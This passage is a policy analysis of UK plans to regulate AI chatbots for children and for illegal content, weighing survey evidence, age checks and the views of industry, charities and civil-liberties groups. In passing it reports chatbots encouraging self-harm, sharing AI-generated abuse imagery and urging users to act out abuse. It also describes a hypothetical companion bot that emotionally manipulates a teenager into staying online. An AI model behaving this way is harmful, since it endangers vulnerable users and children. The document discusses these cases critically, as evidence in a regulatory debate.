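Other surveys found broadly similar patterns but asked different questions. Earlier Ofcom research, reported by digit.fyi, found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. The later figure of 9% covers only children who use chatbots, so the two figures do not show that companionship use has fallen. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* found that 23% of child users had asked chatbots for advice, on anything from clothes to mental health, and that 15% would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

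All these surveys rely on what children say they do, and none shows whether chatbots harmed them. On the same day as its survey, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. Children of the Digital Age says the paper considers risks beyond single harmful messages, and argues that safety tests should therefore cover long conversations. The government's planned breaks are aimed at this kind of risk, but they only limit how long a child talks and don't change how the chatbot behaves.

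### Why there is no general ban for under-16s

Many respondents would have supported a general ban. In the full questionnaire, about 66% of respondents and 77% of parents wanted a minimum age for chatbots, either alone or with limits on features. Only 11% of respondents wanted limits on features without a minimum age, the option closest to what the government chose for general assistants.

The question did not name an age, so somebody who wanted to close chatbots to under-13s and somebody who wanted to ban them for everyone under 18 would have given the same answer. The organisations that wrote to DSIT did disagree about the age. Some wanted to keep under-13s off higher-risk services such as companion apps, some wanted to close companion apps to everyone under 18, and some wanted to ban chatbots for under-16s. The figures therefore show wide support for some age limit, but not for 16 in particular.

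The case for a general ban is that it would be simple and would cover risks nobody has yet identified. Parents would not have to work out which features were safe, and companies could not redesign a product to fall outside a narrow definition. It would also deal directly with emotional dependence by stopping a 14-year-old, for example, from using chatbots they could become attached to.

The main argument against a total ban is that children would lose a tool most of them use, chiefly for learning. DSIT cited polling by Nominet in which 58% of 8- to 17-year-olds said AI made their lives better and 12% disagreed. Industry and civil society groups told the department that chatbots helped children with special educational needs or disabilities, and that some pupils found it easier to ask a chatbot for help than an adult. Ofcom found that more than five times as many child users did schoolwork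 with chatbots as used them for company, so a total ban would remove far more ordinary use than risky use.

DSIT's preference for limits on features seems to fit the evidence better, but the limits it chose do little about chatbots that imitate friendship. Eighty percent of respondents considered this imitation risky, the same share as for sexual content. DSIT could have restricted it for under-16s while still letting them use chatbots for help with fractions. It wrote that the government "reserves the right to take more action".

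The social media ban will affect some chatbots anyway. The government plans to follow Australia's model, which covers platforms whose purpose is social interaction, such as Snapchat, Instagram and X. If under-16s cannot use those platforms, they will also lose access to the chatbots built into them, including Grok's account on X. They could still use ChatGPT or a standalone companion app. The government does not intend the ban to cover messaging services such as WhatsApp, so chatbots inside those would also stay available.

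Children who lose their social media accounts might spend more time with chatbots. The consultation paper mentioned a related warning from two charities, the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, that banning only a few popular services could push children towards less regulated ones. A companion app with no duties under the Online Safety Act would be among the worst alternatives.

### Age checks and VPNs

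Even the narrower rules require a chatbot provider to know which users are under 18. The provider of a specialist sexual chatbot could check every user's age before giving access, but the provider of a general assistant would have to find out which of its millions of users needed breaks and which could use adult features, or treat everyone as a child until they proved they were adults. The planned rules could therefore affect many adults who have no interest in sexual roleplay.

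Checking users' ages is easier with a limit of 18 than it would have been with a limit of 16. DSIT wrote that current methods are generally effective at telling adults from under-18s, but that fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Teenagers are less likely to have formal identification, and an Australian trial found that estimating age from a face was less accurate for younger users. The trial also found more uncertainty close to the limit, whether it was 16 or 18. Some 17-year-olds would therefore still pass as adults, and some young adults would have to show more proof.

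The government expects many adults to avoid a new age check on social media. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says an account may be enough if it is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that is already age-verified. Account age will help few chatbot users, because ChatGPT opened to the public only in 2022. People who use a free assistant without an account would meet none of these conditions.

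Respondents' doubts were mostly about privacy and evasion. When asked what age restrictions on chatbots would do, 11–25% of respondents raised the risk that age checks would expose personal data, and 6–10% expected children to get round them easily. On age checks in general, 63% agreed that adults should complete them more often if this made children safer, but 30% strongly disagreed. Opinion was unusually polarised, with only 3% choosing the neutral answer.

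VPNs are an obvious way round such checks. Daily VPN use in the UK rose from about 650,000 people before the Act's age checks became mandatory in July 2025 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell back. DSIT said early evidence did not suggest that children caused the peak, but that nobody could know how many users were children.

In July the government decided not to ban VPNs or require age checks for them. DSIT noted that 38% of respondents to the full questionnaire wanted the government to prioritise educating children, while 34% preferred to restrict children's access to VPNs. The respondents were self-selected, so a four-point gap is a weak reason for choosing either approach.

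An age limit on VPNs would not affect the most common ways children get round age checks. DSIT cited research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted to getting round them. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds) and borrowing somebody else's account (9%). Only 8% of children had used a VPN in the past year, and two thirds of those did so to protect their personal data. A proper age check would stop children from entering a false date of birth, but not from using an older sister's account after she had passed the check.

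Kape Technologies, a VPN company with a commercial interest in the outcome, objected that checking everyone's age would reduce the privacy of millions of lawful adult users and create new security risks. The NSPCC, which has no such interest, also opposed a ban, arguing that it would take away privacy protections from children without making them meaningfully safer. Other respondents warned that restrictions could be especially hard on LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse.

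DSIT instead asked Ofcom to research how services can detect VPNs and other ways round their checks, and said that companies covered by the new rules would have to take "robust steps" to prevent evasion. It promised guidance for parents and an update within a year of the social media restrictions taking effect. The government says it will go further if evasion has become a significant problem by then and companies are not dealing with it.

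### The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026

The children's rules need a separate legal power because section 216A, the power over illegal AI content, is limited to crime. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 provides that power by letting ministers make regulations to control children's access to online services.

Ministers must use this power, unlike the one in section 216A. If the deadlines Osborne Clarke described run from 29 April 2026, when the Act became law, ministers had to report by late July and must lay regulations by late April 2027. The June and July announcements came before the first deadline and included a timetable.

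That timetable puts social media first. DSIT said in July that it intended to lay regulations on the under-16 ban by the end of 2026 and expected them to take effect in spring 2027. It promised the remaining regulations, which appear to include the chatbot rules, within a year of the July document. If the social media regulations alone are enough to meet the Act's apparent deadline, the chatbot rules could arrive after it, as late as July 2027.

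The July timetable gave a firm date only for the social media ban, but after the June announcement parents could reasonably have expected the chatbot rules by spring 2027 too. The June press release presented the age limit for sexualised chatbots as part of one package and said that protections should come into force that spring. The fact sheet published with it gave the same date, but its summary of what was changing did not mention chatbots.

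As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether ministers have laid even the social media regulations. No regulations on breaks or sexualised chatbots appear to have been published. Burnham's government inherited the promises from Starmer's and must still make regulations under the Act, but ministers can change which chatbots and features those regulations cover.

The two legal routes could eventually give the same company two sets of duties. A companion app might have to reduce the risk of illegal content for all users under one set of regulations, and check ages and impose breaks under another. Ministers could simplify this by defining chatbots the same way in both. Otherwise, a product could count as an AI service under one set of regulations but as an exempt business chatbot under the other.

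## Responses from companies, child-safety groups and civil-liberties groups

No major group seems to have opposed making chatbot providers deal with illegal content, but groups disagree about how far the rules should go. The technology industry wants the rules to cover fewer services, while child-safety groups want them to cover more kinds of harm. Civil-liberties groups worry about what companies will do to lawful conversations to comply. Many of the groups' comments were about the wider children's package, so their views on chatbots and illegal content are sometimes hard to separate from their views on age limits.

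### What the companies have said

The companies behind the best-known chatbots have said very little about the plan. OpenAI's web page *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, commits the company to complying with the Act but does not mention extending the duties to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI do not seem to have published a position on the extension.

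They may be waiting for draft regulations or making their case to ministers in private, so their silence does not mean that they agree. Owen Bennett, who formerly led Ofcom's international work on online safety, gave Yan another possible explanation. He said large technology companies see online safety as a cost of doing business and fight much harder over competition law. If he is right, the biggest firms probably expect to cope with the duties, though the makers of small companion apps may not.

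The fullest industry response came from techUK, a trade association for more than 1,100 technology companies. techUK's *Children Online* (2026), published twelve days before the children's consultation closed, calls extending the Act's duties to more chatbots "in principle, reasonable". techUK objects mainly to the likely scope. It wants new AI obligations to apply narrowly to companion services and ministers to expressly exclude AI features built into other products.

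techUK's best argument is that a bot that simulates intimacy poses very different risks from an AI tutor inside a school's software. Rules that treated them alike would burden the tutor's maker and might give the companion bot too little attention. techUK suggests asking whether a service encourages strong emotional attachment, whether it personalises its answers in ways that deepen dependence, and whether children use it when they are already vulnerable.

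Those tests are sensible for rules on emotional dependence but poor for rules on illegal content, because somebody who wants a fake nude of a colleague needs an image editor rather than a companion. If ministers limited the regulations this way, they could easily miss Grok's own app, which is a large part of the reason for the regulations.

The proposal also fits badly with techUK's general principle that a service's legal duties should depend on its features, not its label. "Companion" is a label, and a company could try to avoid it by marketing its bot as an assistant. Proportionate duties would better address the worry about tutors, because a provider that found few risks would need few measures. Ministers could also use section 216A to exempt low-risk tools.

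### Cost and legal certainty

techUK warns that rules drawn too broadly bring compliance costs that "protect nobody", but gives no estimate of those costs. For the largest companies the extra cost is probably modest, because they have already built much of what the duties would require. OpenAI says it uses classifiers, hash matching and reasoning models to find illegal and harmful content, and aims to review most reports and appeals within ten business days.

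OpenAI also has to do similar work for the European Union. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August the EU gave the company four months to comply with rules on assessing and reducing risks, including risks from illegal content and risks to users' well-being. These rules overlap only partly with the British plan. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the EU decision covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not its conversational part.

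Small providers have a stronger case on cost. *Briefing*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, says that small sites have closed because their owners feared they could not comply with the existing Act. Some owners may have misjudged what the Act required, but their users still lost the sites. Many companion apps run on another company's model, so a small team may not know how the developer tested it. Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers to define control "across the entire AI supply chain", according to Parallel Parliament. Regulations that did this could require developers to share test results with the small firms that build on their models.

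The extension would settle whether the Act covers generative AI at all, but not whether a chatbot's output can meet the definition of illegal content. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that if the output cannot meet that definition, a provider has nothing it is required to act on. This might help a careless company in court, but companies that want to comply would still need help deciding what to build. Clearer definitions would solve this problem, but applying the Act to fewer services would not.

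techUK's *Blanket social media bans will push children to less moderated platforms* (2026) says that industry prefers a stronger Online Safety Act to new frameworks that duplicate it. The government has done much as industry wanted on this point, since section 216A works by amending the existing Act.

### Why child-safety groups called it a first step

The government's February press release, *PM*, included statements from two children's charities. Ministers choose which statements to include, so some praise was to be expected, but both charities also asked for further measures. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, welcomed Starmer's promise to act quickly and called for an end to addictive design. Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, which works on online safety and suicide prevention. He called the announcement a "welcome downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act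 that would make product safety a condition of doing business in the UK.

Burrows had been making this argument for some time. In The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025), he complained that firms were rushing out chatbots to win market share and that Ofcom had not been clear enough about regulating them.

Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, called the extension "a positive first step". It said that more people were using chatbots for mental health support, often because of long waits for NHS care, and that some chatbots told people how to harm themselves or encouraged them to do it. The illegal content duties would cover only part of this, because encouraging serious self-harm is a crime but giving factual information about it often is not. Samaritans warned that the change would have the necessary impact only if Ofcom was prepared to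 act urgently.

The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, was pleased that Starmer was closing loopholes, but complained that technology firms were able "to mark their own homework". The extension would not stop this, because providers would write their own risk assessments, though Ofcom could reject a bad one, as it provisionally did with Im.ge's. The online safety charity SWGfL also welcomes the change in *No platform gets a free pass*, and asks the government to hold companies accountable for how they design and run their services.

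The most detailed requests came from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet, and other child-protection bodies. Their May 2026 paper, *Collective recommendations for tackling the risks of online child sexual abuse and exploitation*, reports that chatbot services have shared AI-generated CSAM and encouraged users to act out abuse. The groups welcomed section 216A but described it as introducing duties, when it only lets ministers create them. They also reported a 260-fold rise in AI-generated abuse videos, but an increase that large usually starts from a small number, and the figure does not show how many of the videos came from chatbots.

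These groups want the regulations to include transparency notices, compulsory product testing and penalties for companies that fail to manage their risks. They also want chatbots to be required to mention services such as Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own or someone else's behaviour, when a user asks about abuse images. If a user asked about experiencing abuse, the chatbot would have to direct them to urgent support. The groups cite evidence that such warnings change the behaviour of people at risk of offending. Some of it comes from the charity that runs the helpline, but the measure would be cheap and easy for a chatbot to carry out.

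One of their requests is for action against bots that "simulate the offence of sexual communication with a child", but the existing crimes fit chatbots poorly. That offence requires a real child on the other side, so it probably doesn't cover an adult's written roleplay with a bot pretending to be 12. If a bot sends sexual messages to a real child, there may be no adult sender to prosecute.

Other campaigners thought the government had chosen the wrong approach. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) summarises a joint statement by 31 organisations and individuals who backed the criminal offences proposed by Baroness Kidron and warned that the government's plan did not address systemic harms beyond illegal content. Lorna Woods made the same criticism, calling the result "a partial solution".

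Suppose a companion bot tells a lonely 15-year-old that her friends will never understand her the way it does, and pleads with her to stay whenever she tries to log off. This probably doesn't encourage any crime, so the plan's illegal content duties would not cover it. The government can reply that the evidence of harm is still thin and that it plans regular breaks for children, but breaks would not change how the bot behaves.

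### Safety standards before launch

In its response to the children's consultation, the children's rights organisation 5Rights makes a more ambitious proposal, arguing that digital services should have to meet safety standards before they reach children, as toys, food, medicines and vehicles do. It wants services to prove that they meet standards on safety, privacy and age-appropriate design before serving 13- to 18-year-olds. 5Rights made the detailed proposal for social media, but the principle would apply equally to chatbots. It also leads a coalition of 25 children's organisations, including the NSPCC and Girlguiding, which called for action on business models and product design in 5Rights' *Children’s groups call on UK Government to tackle root causes*.

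Certification could help testers find dangerous faults before children do. But a company can change a chatbot's model overnight, unlike a toy, which stays much the same after it passes its test. Requiring a new certificate for every version would also delay safety fixes. A regulator could instead certify how a company tests its models and responds to failures. This would be close to the Act's risk assessment, with an outside check before launch.

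techUK would rather Ofcom oversaw risk assessments for each service, but it is closer to 5Rights than this suggests. It accepts that some intervention is warranted where a company designs its platform around keeping children online for very long periods. It also praises the Department for Education's standards against manipulative design in AI tutors. Both organisations therefore accept that lawful design can justify regulation. They disagree about whether a company should have to prove that its product is safe before children use it.

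They also differ on Ofcom's codes. The Internet Watch Foundation and its partners want to abolish the rule that a company following a code counts as complying, because they think it discourages companies from doing more. For companies, the rule is one of the main ways to be certain that they are complying. The dispute could be sharper over chatbots, because Ofcom's first code for them might contain few tested measures. A provider could follow the code while a serious known problem remained, but without the rule a small firm would have to guess what Ofcom wanted. Parliament could keep the rule only for risks that the code addresses.

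### Lawful speech and over-blocking

In *Online harms*, Open Rights Group's response to the February package, James Baker accuses the government of "playing whack-a-mole" with individual harms and product features instead of confronting the power of dominant technology firms. He also criticises ministers for abandoning comprehensive AI regulation. The group objected to the new ministerial powers, and Baker said the government had not spoken to civil-liberties groups about the proposals.

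Its evidence on lawful speech comes from the existing Act, under which it says platforms have censored the wrong posts. Companies have a reason to block too much, because they risk a large fine for failing to deal with illegal content but rarely face one for removing lawful content. The problem could be harder to notice with chatbots, because a user who gets a vague answer may never learn that the company held back a better one, whereas social network users can usually see that their post has gone.

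*The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), published by the free-expression campaign group Index on Censorship, makes a related argument about the right to receive information. In it, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, says that heavy restrictions on chatbots would reduce the range of views people can find, even when only one person sees each answer. The argument becomes stronger as more people use chatbots to look things up.

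The best reply to concerns about blocking lawful material is that the promised duties cover only criminal content, and that ministers can require AI providers to consider free expression and handle complaints. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Providers judge content by a lower standard than a criminal court, so they will sometimes block material that a court would have cleared. Automated filters will make further mistakes.

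The new duties do not exist yet, so nobody can know how much lawful material chatbots would withhold because of them. Ministers could require providers to measure this. For example, a company that added a filter against drug dealing could test whether its chatbot still explained drug laws and the risks of an overdose. Publishing the results would let Ofcom and campaigners see whether the filter blocked too much.

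### Monitoring private conversations

Civil-liberties groups have wider concerns about privacy under the Act, but they do not seem to have published a detailed objection to monitoring chatbot conversations. The strongest evidence for such an objection comes from Samaritans. If people tell chatbots about their mental health because they can't get NHS care, they are sharing some of the most sensitive information they have. Some may stop if they think staff or the police could read it.

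However, a chatbot company already has to process every message to answer it, so a filter would not expose a private conversation in the way that scanning encrypted messages between friends would. OpenAI already uses automated systems to look for illegal content. The greater danger is what a company does with a message after a filter flags it. Blocking one answer without keeping a record intrudes much less than storing conversations for years and showing them to staff. The regulations could limit how long companies keep flagged messages and when a person can read them.

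Privacy campaigners have some reason to doubt that such limits would last. The Internet Watch Foundation and its partners also want companies to check for CSAM before messages are encrypted, and ministers to consider mandatory detection on all devices. These are separate proposals that each need their own justification, but someone who accepted monitoring of chatbots could reasonably expect child-safety groups to use it as a precedent.

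### Pressure for identity checks

Open Rights Group's most specific complaint about chatbots is that age limits on them, together with the other proposed restrictions, would make millions more people hand over biometric data. It notes that platforms, not users, choose the age-checking company. Roblox, Reddit and Discord use Persona, in which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data analytics firm Palantir, has invested heavily. Thiel's investment is not evidence that Persona misuses data. The group is more persuasive when it asks for compulsory privacy and security standards, and the trade association for age-checking companies signed its letter. techUK also wants a national standard that keeps data collection to a minimum.

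The illegal content duties would protect both adults and children, so they would not by themselves require anyone to prove their age. Most of the pressure for age checks comes from the separate children's rules and the existing checks for pornography. Bans on users who generate CSAM could add pressure to identify users, because a company can recognise a returning offender more easily if it knows who its users are.

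Paige Collings and Jillian York argue in a July 2026 article on the social media ban that there is still no reliable way to check every internet user's age while preserving privacy. OpenAI's age prediction could spare many adults from showing documents, but it relies on information about users, so it also reduces their privacy.

### Private speech or a product's output

When Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in the United States over his death, the company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's messages. The judge rejected that argument in May 2025 and let the case go ahead, according to Index on Censorship. The ruling does not bind British courts.

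Child-safety campaigners treat a chatbot's answers as the output of a product. Tanya Goodin, who runs the advisory firm EthicAI, told Index that AI developers cannot use social networks' old defence that they are not publishers, because they design the chatbot and choose its training data. Clement-Jones told peers, "A bot does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it." Air Canada lost a case in 2024 in which it argued that its customer-service chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Stan makes a similar point about European law, under which classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

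Jonathan Hall, the terrorism law reviewer, is less sure that developers are responsible. He told Index that a chatbot's text depends so heavily on the user's prompts that it is very hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it. This is a good argument against prosecuting engineers but a weaker one against requiring companies to assess risks, because companies can often foresee what users will ask for and would have to take only proportionate steps.

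Hall also said that nobody could draw a "bright line" between human and AI expression. If a man uses ChatGPT to help write an angry letter to his MP, the letter expresses his opinion even if the model generates most of the words, and it is still his speech even if it is called a product's output.

Users' messages and chatbots' answers therefore need different treatment. Users' messages are private speech, and the law should allow companies to inspect them only for good reasons. Companies are responsible for what their chatbots write, though users still have an interest in receiving it. Checking only the answers would protect privacy better, but it would miss crimes that only the user's request reveals. Whether companies should also inspect requests is harder to agree on, and people could still disagree about it even if they all accepted that the answers come from a product.

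### Whether illegality is the right boundary

Index argues that what is legal offline should remain legal online, and it helped defeat a plan to make platforms remove "legal but harmful" material. An advantage of this position is that a minister or company cannot suppress an opinion merely by calling it harmful, because Parliament decides in public what is a crime and the courts interpret the law.

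Child-safety groups respond that a chatbot can do serious harm without producing anything illegal. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who also spoke to Index, gives an example that supports both sides. A teenage boy might ask his AI girlfriend's opinion of Andrew Tate or Jordan Peterson, and the answer could influence him far more than a stranger's post would. But a rule against that influence would require a regulator to judge lawful political opinions.

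Duties that cover only illegal content are too narrow to protect children. The Act already makes social networks keep some lawful material about suicide and eating disorders away from children, so there is little reason to let a chatbot write the same material for a 13-year-old. Limiting the duties to illegal content is easier to defend for adults, who may lawfully read such material elsewhere.

Rules about a chatbot's behaviour might avoid part of the conflict. Ministers could ban bots from claiming to be human or pleading with users not to leave. This would restrict lawful speech less than a list of forbidden topics, because people could still discuss any subject with the bots. A regulator would still face difficult judgements, such as whether to allow a widower a bot that says it has missed him. Section 216A is limited to crime and the planned breaks apply only to under-18s, so neither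 would do much for him if he became dependent on it.
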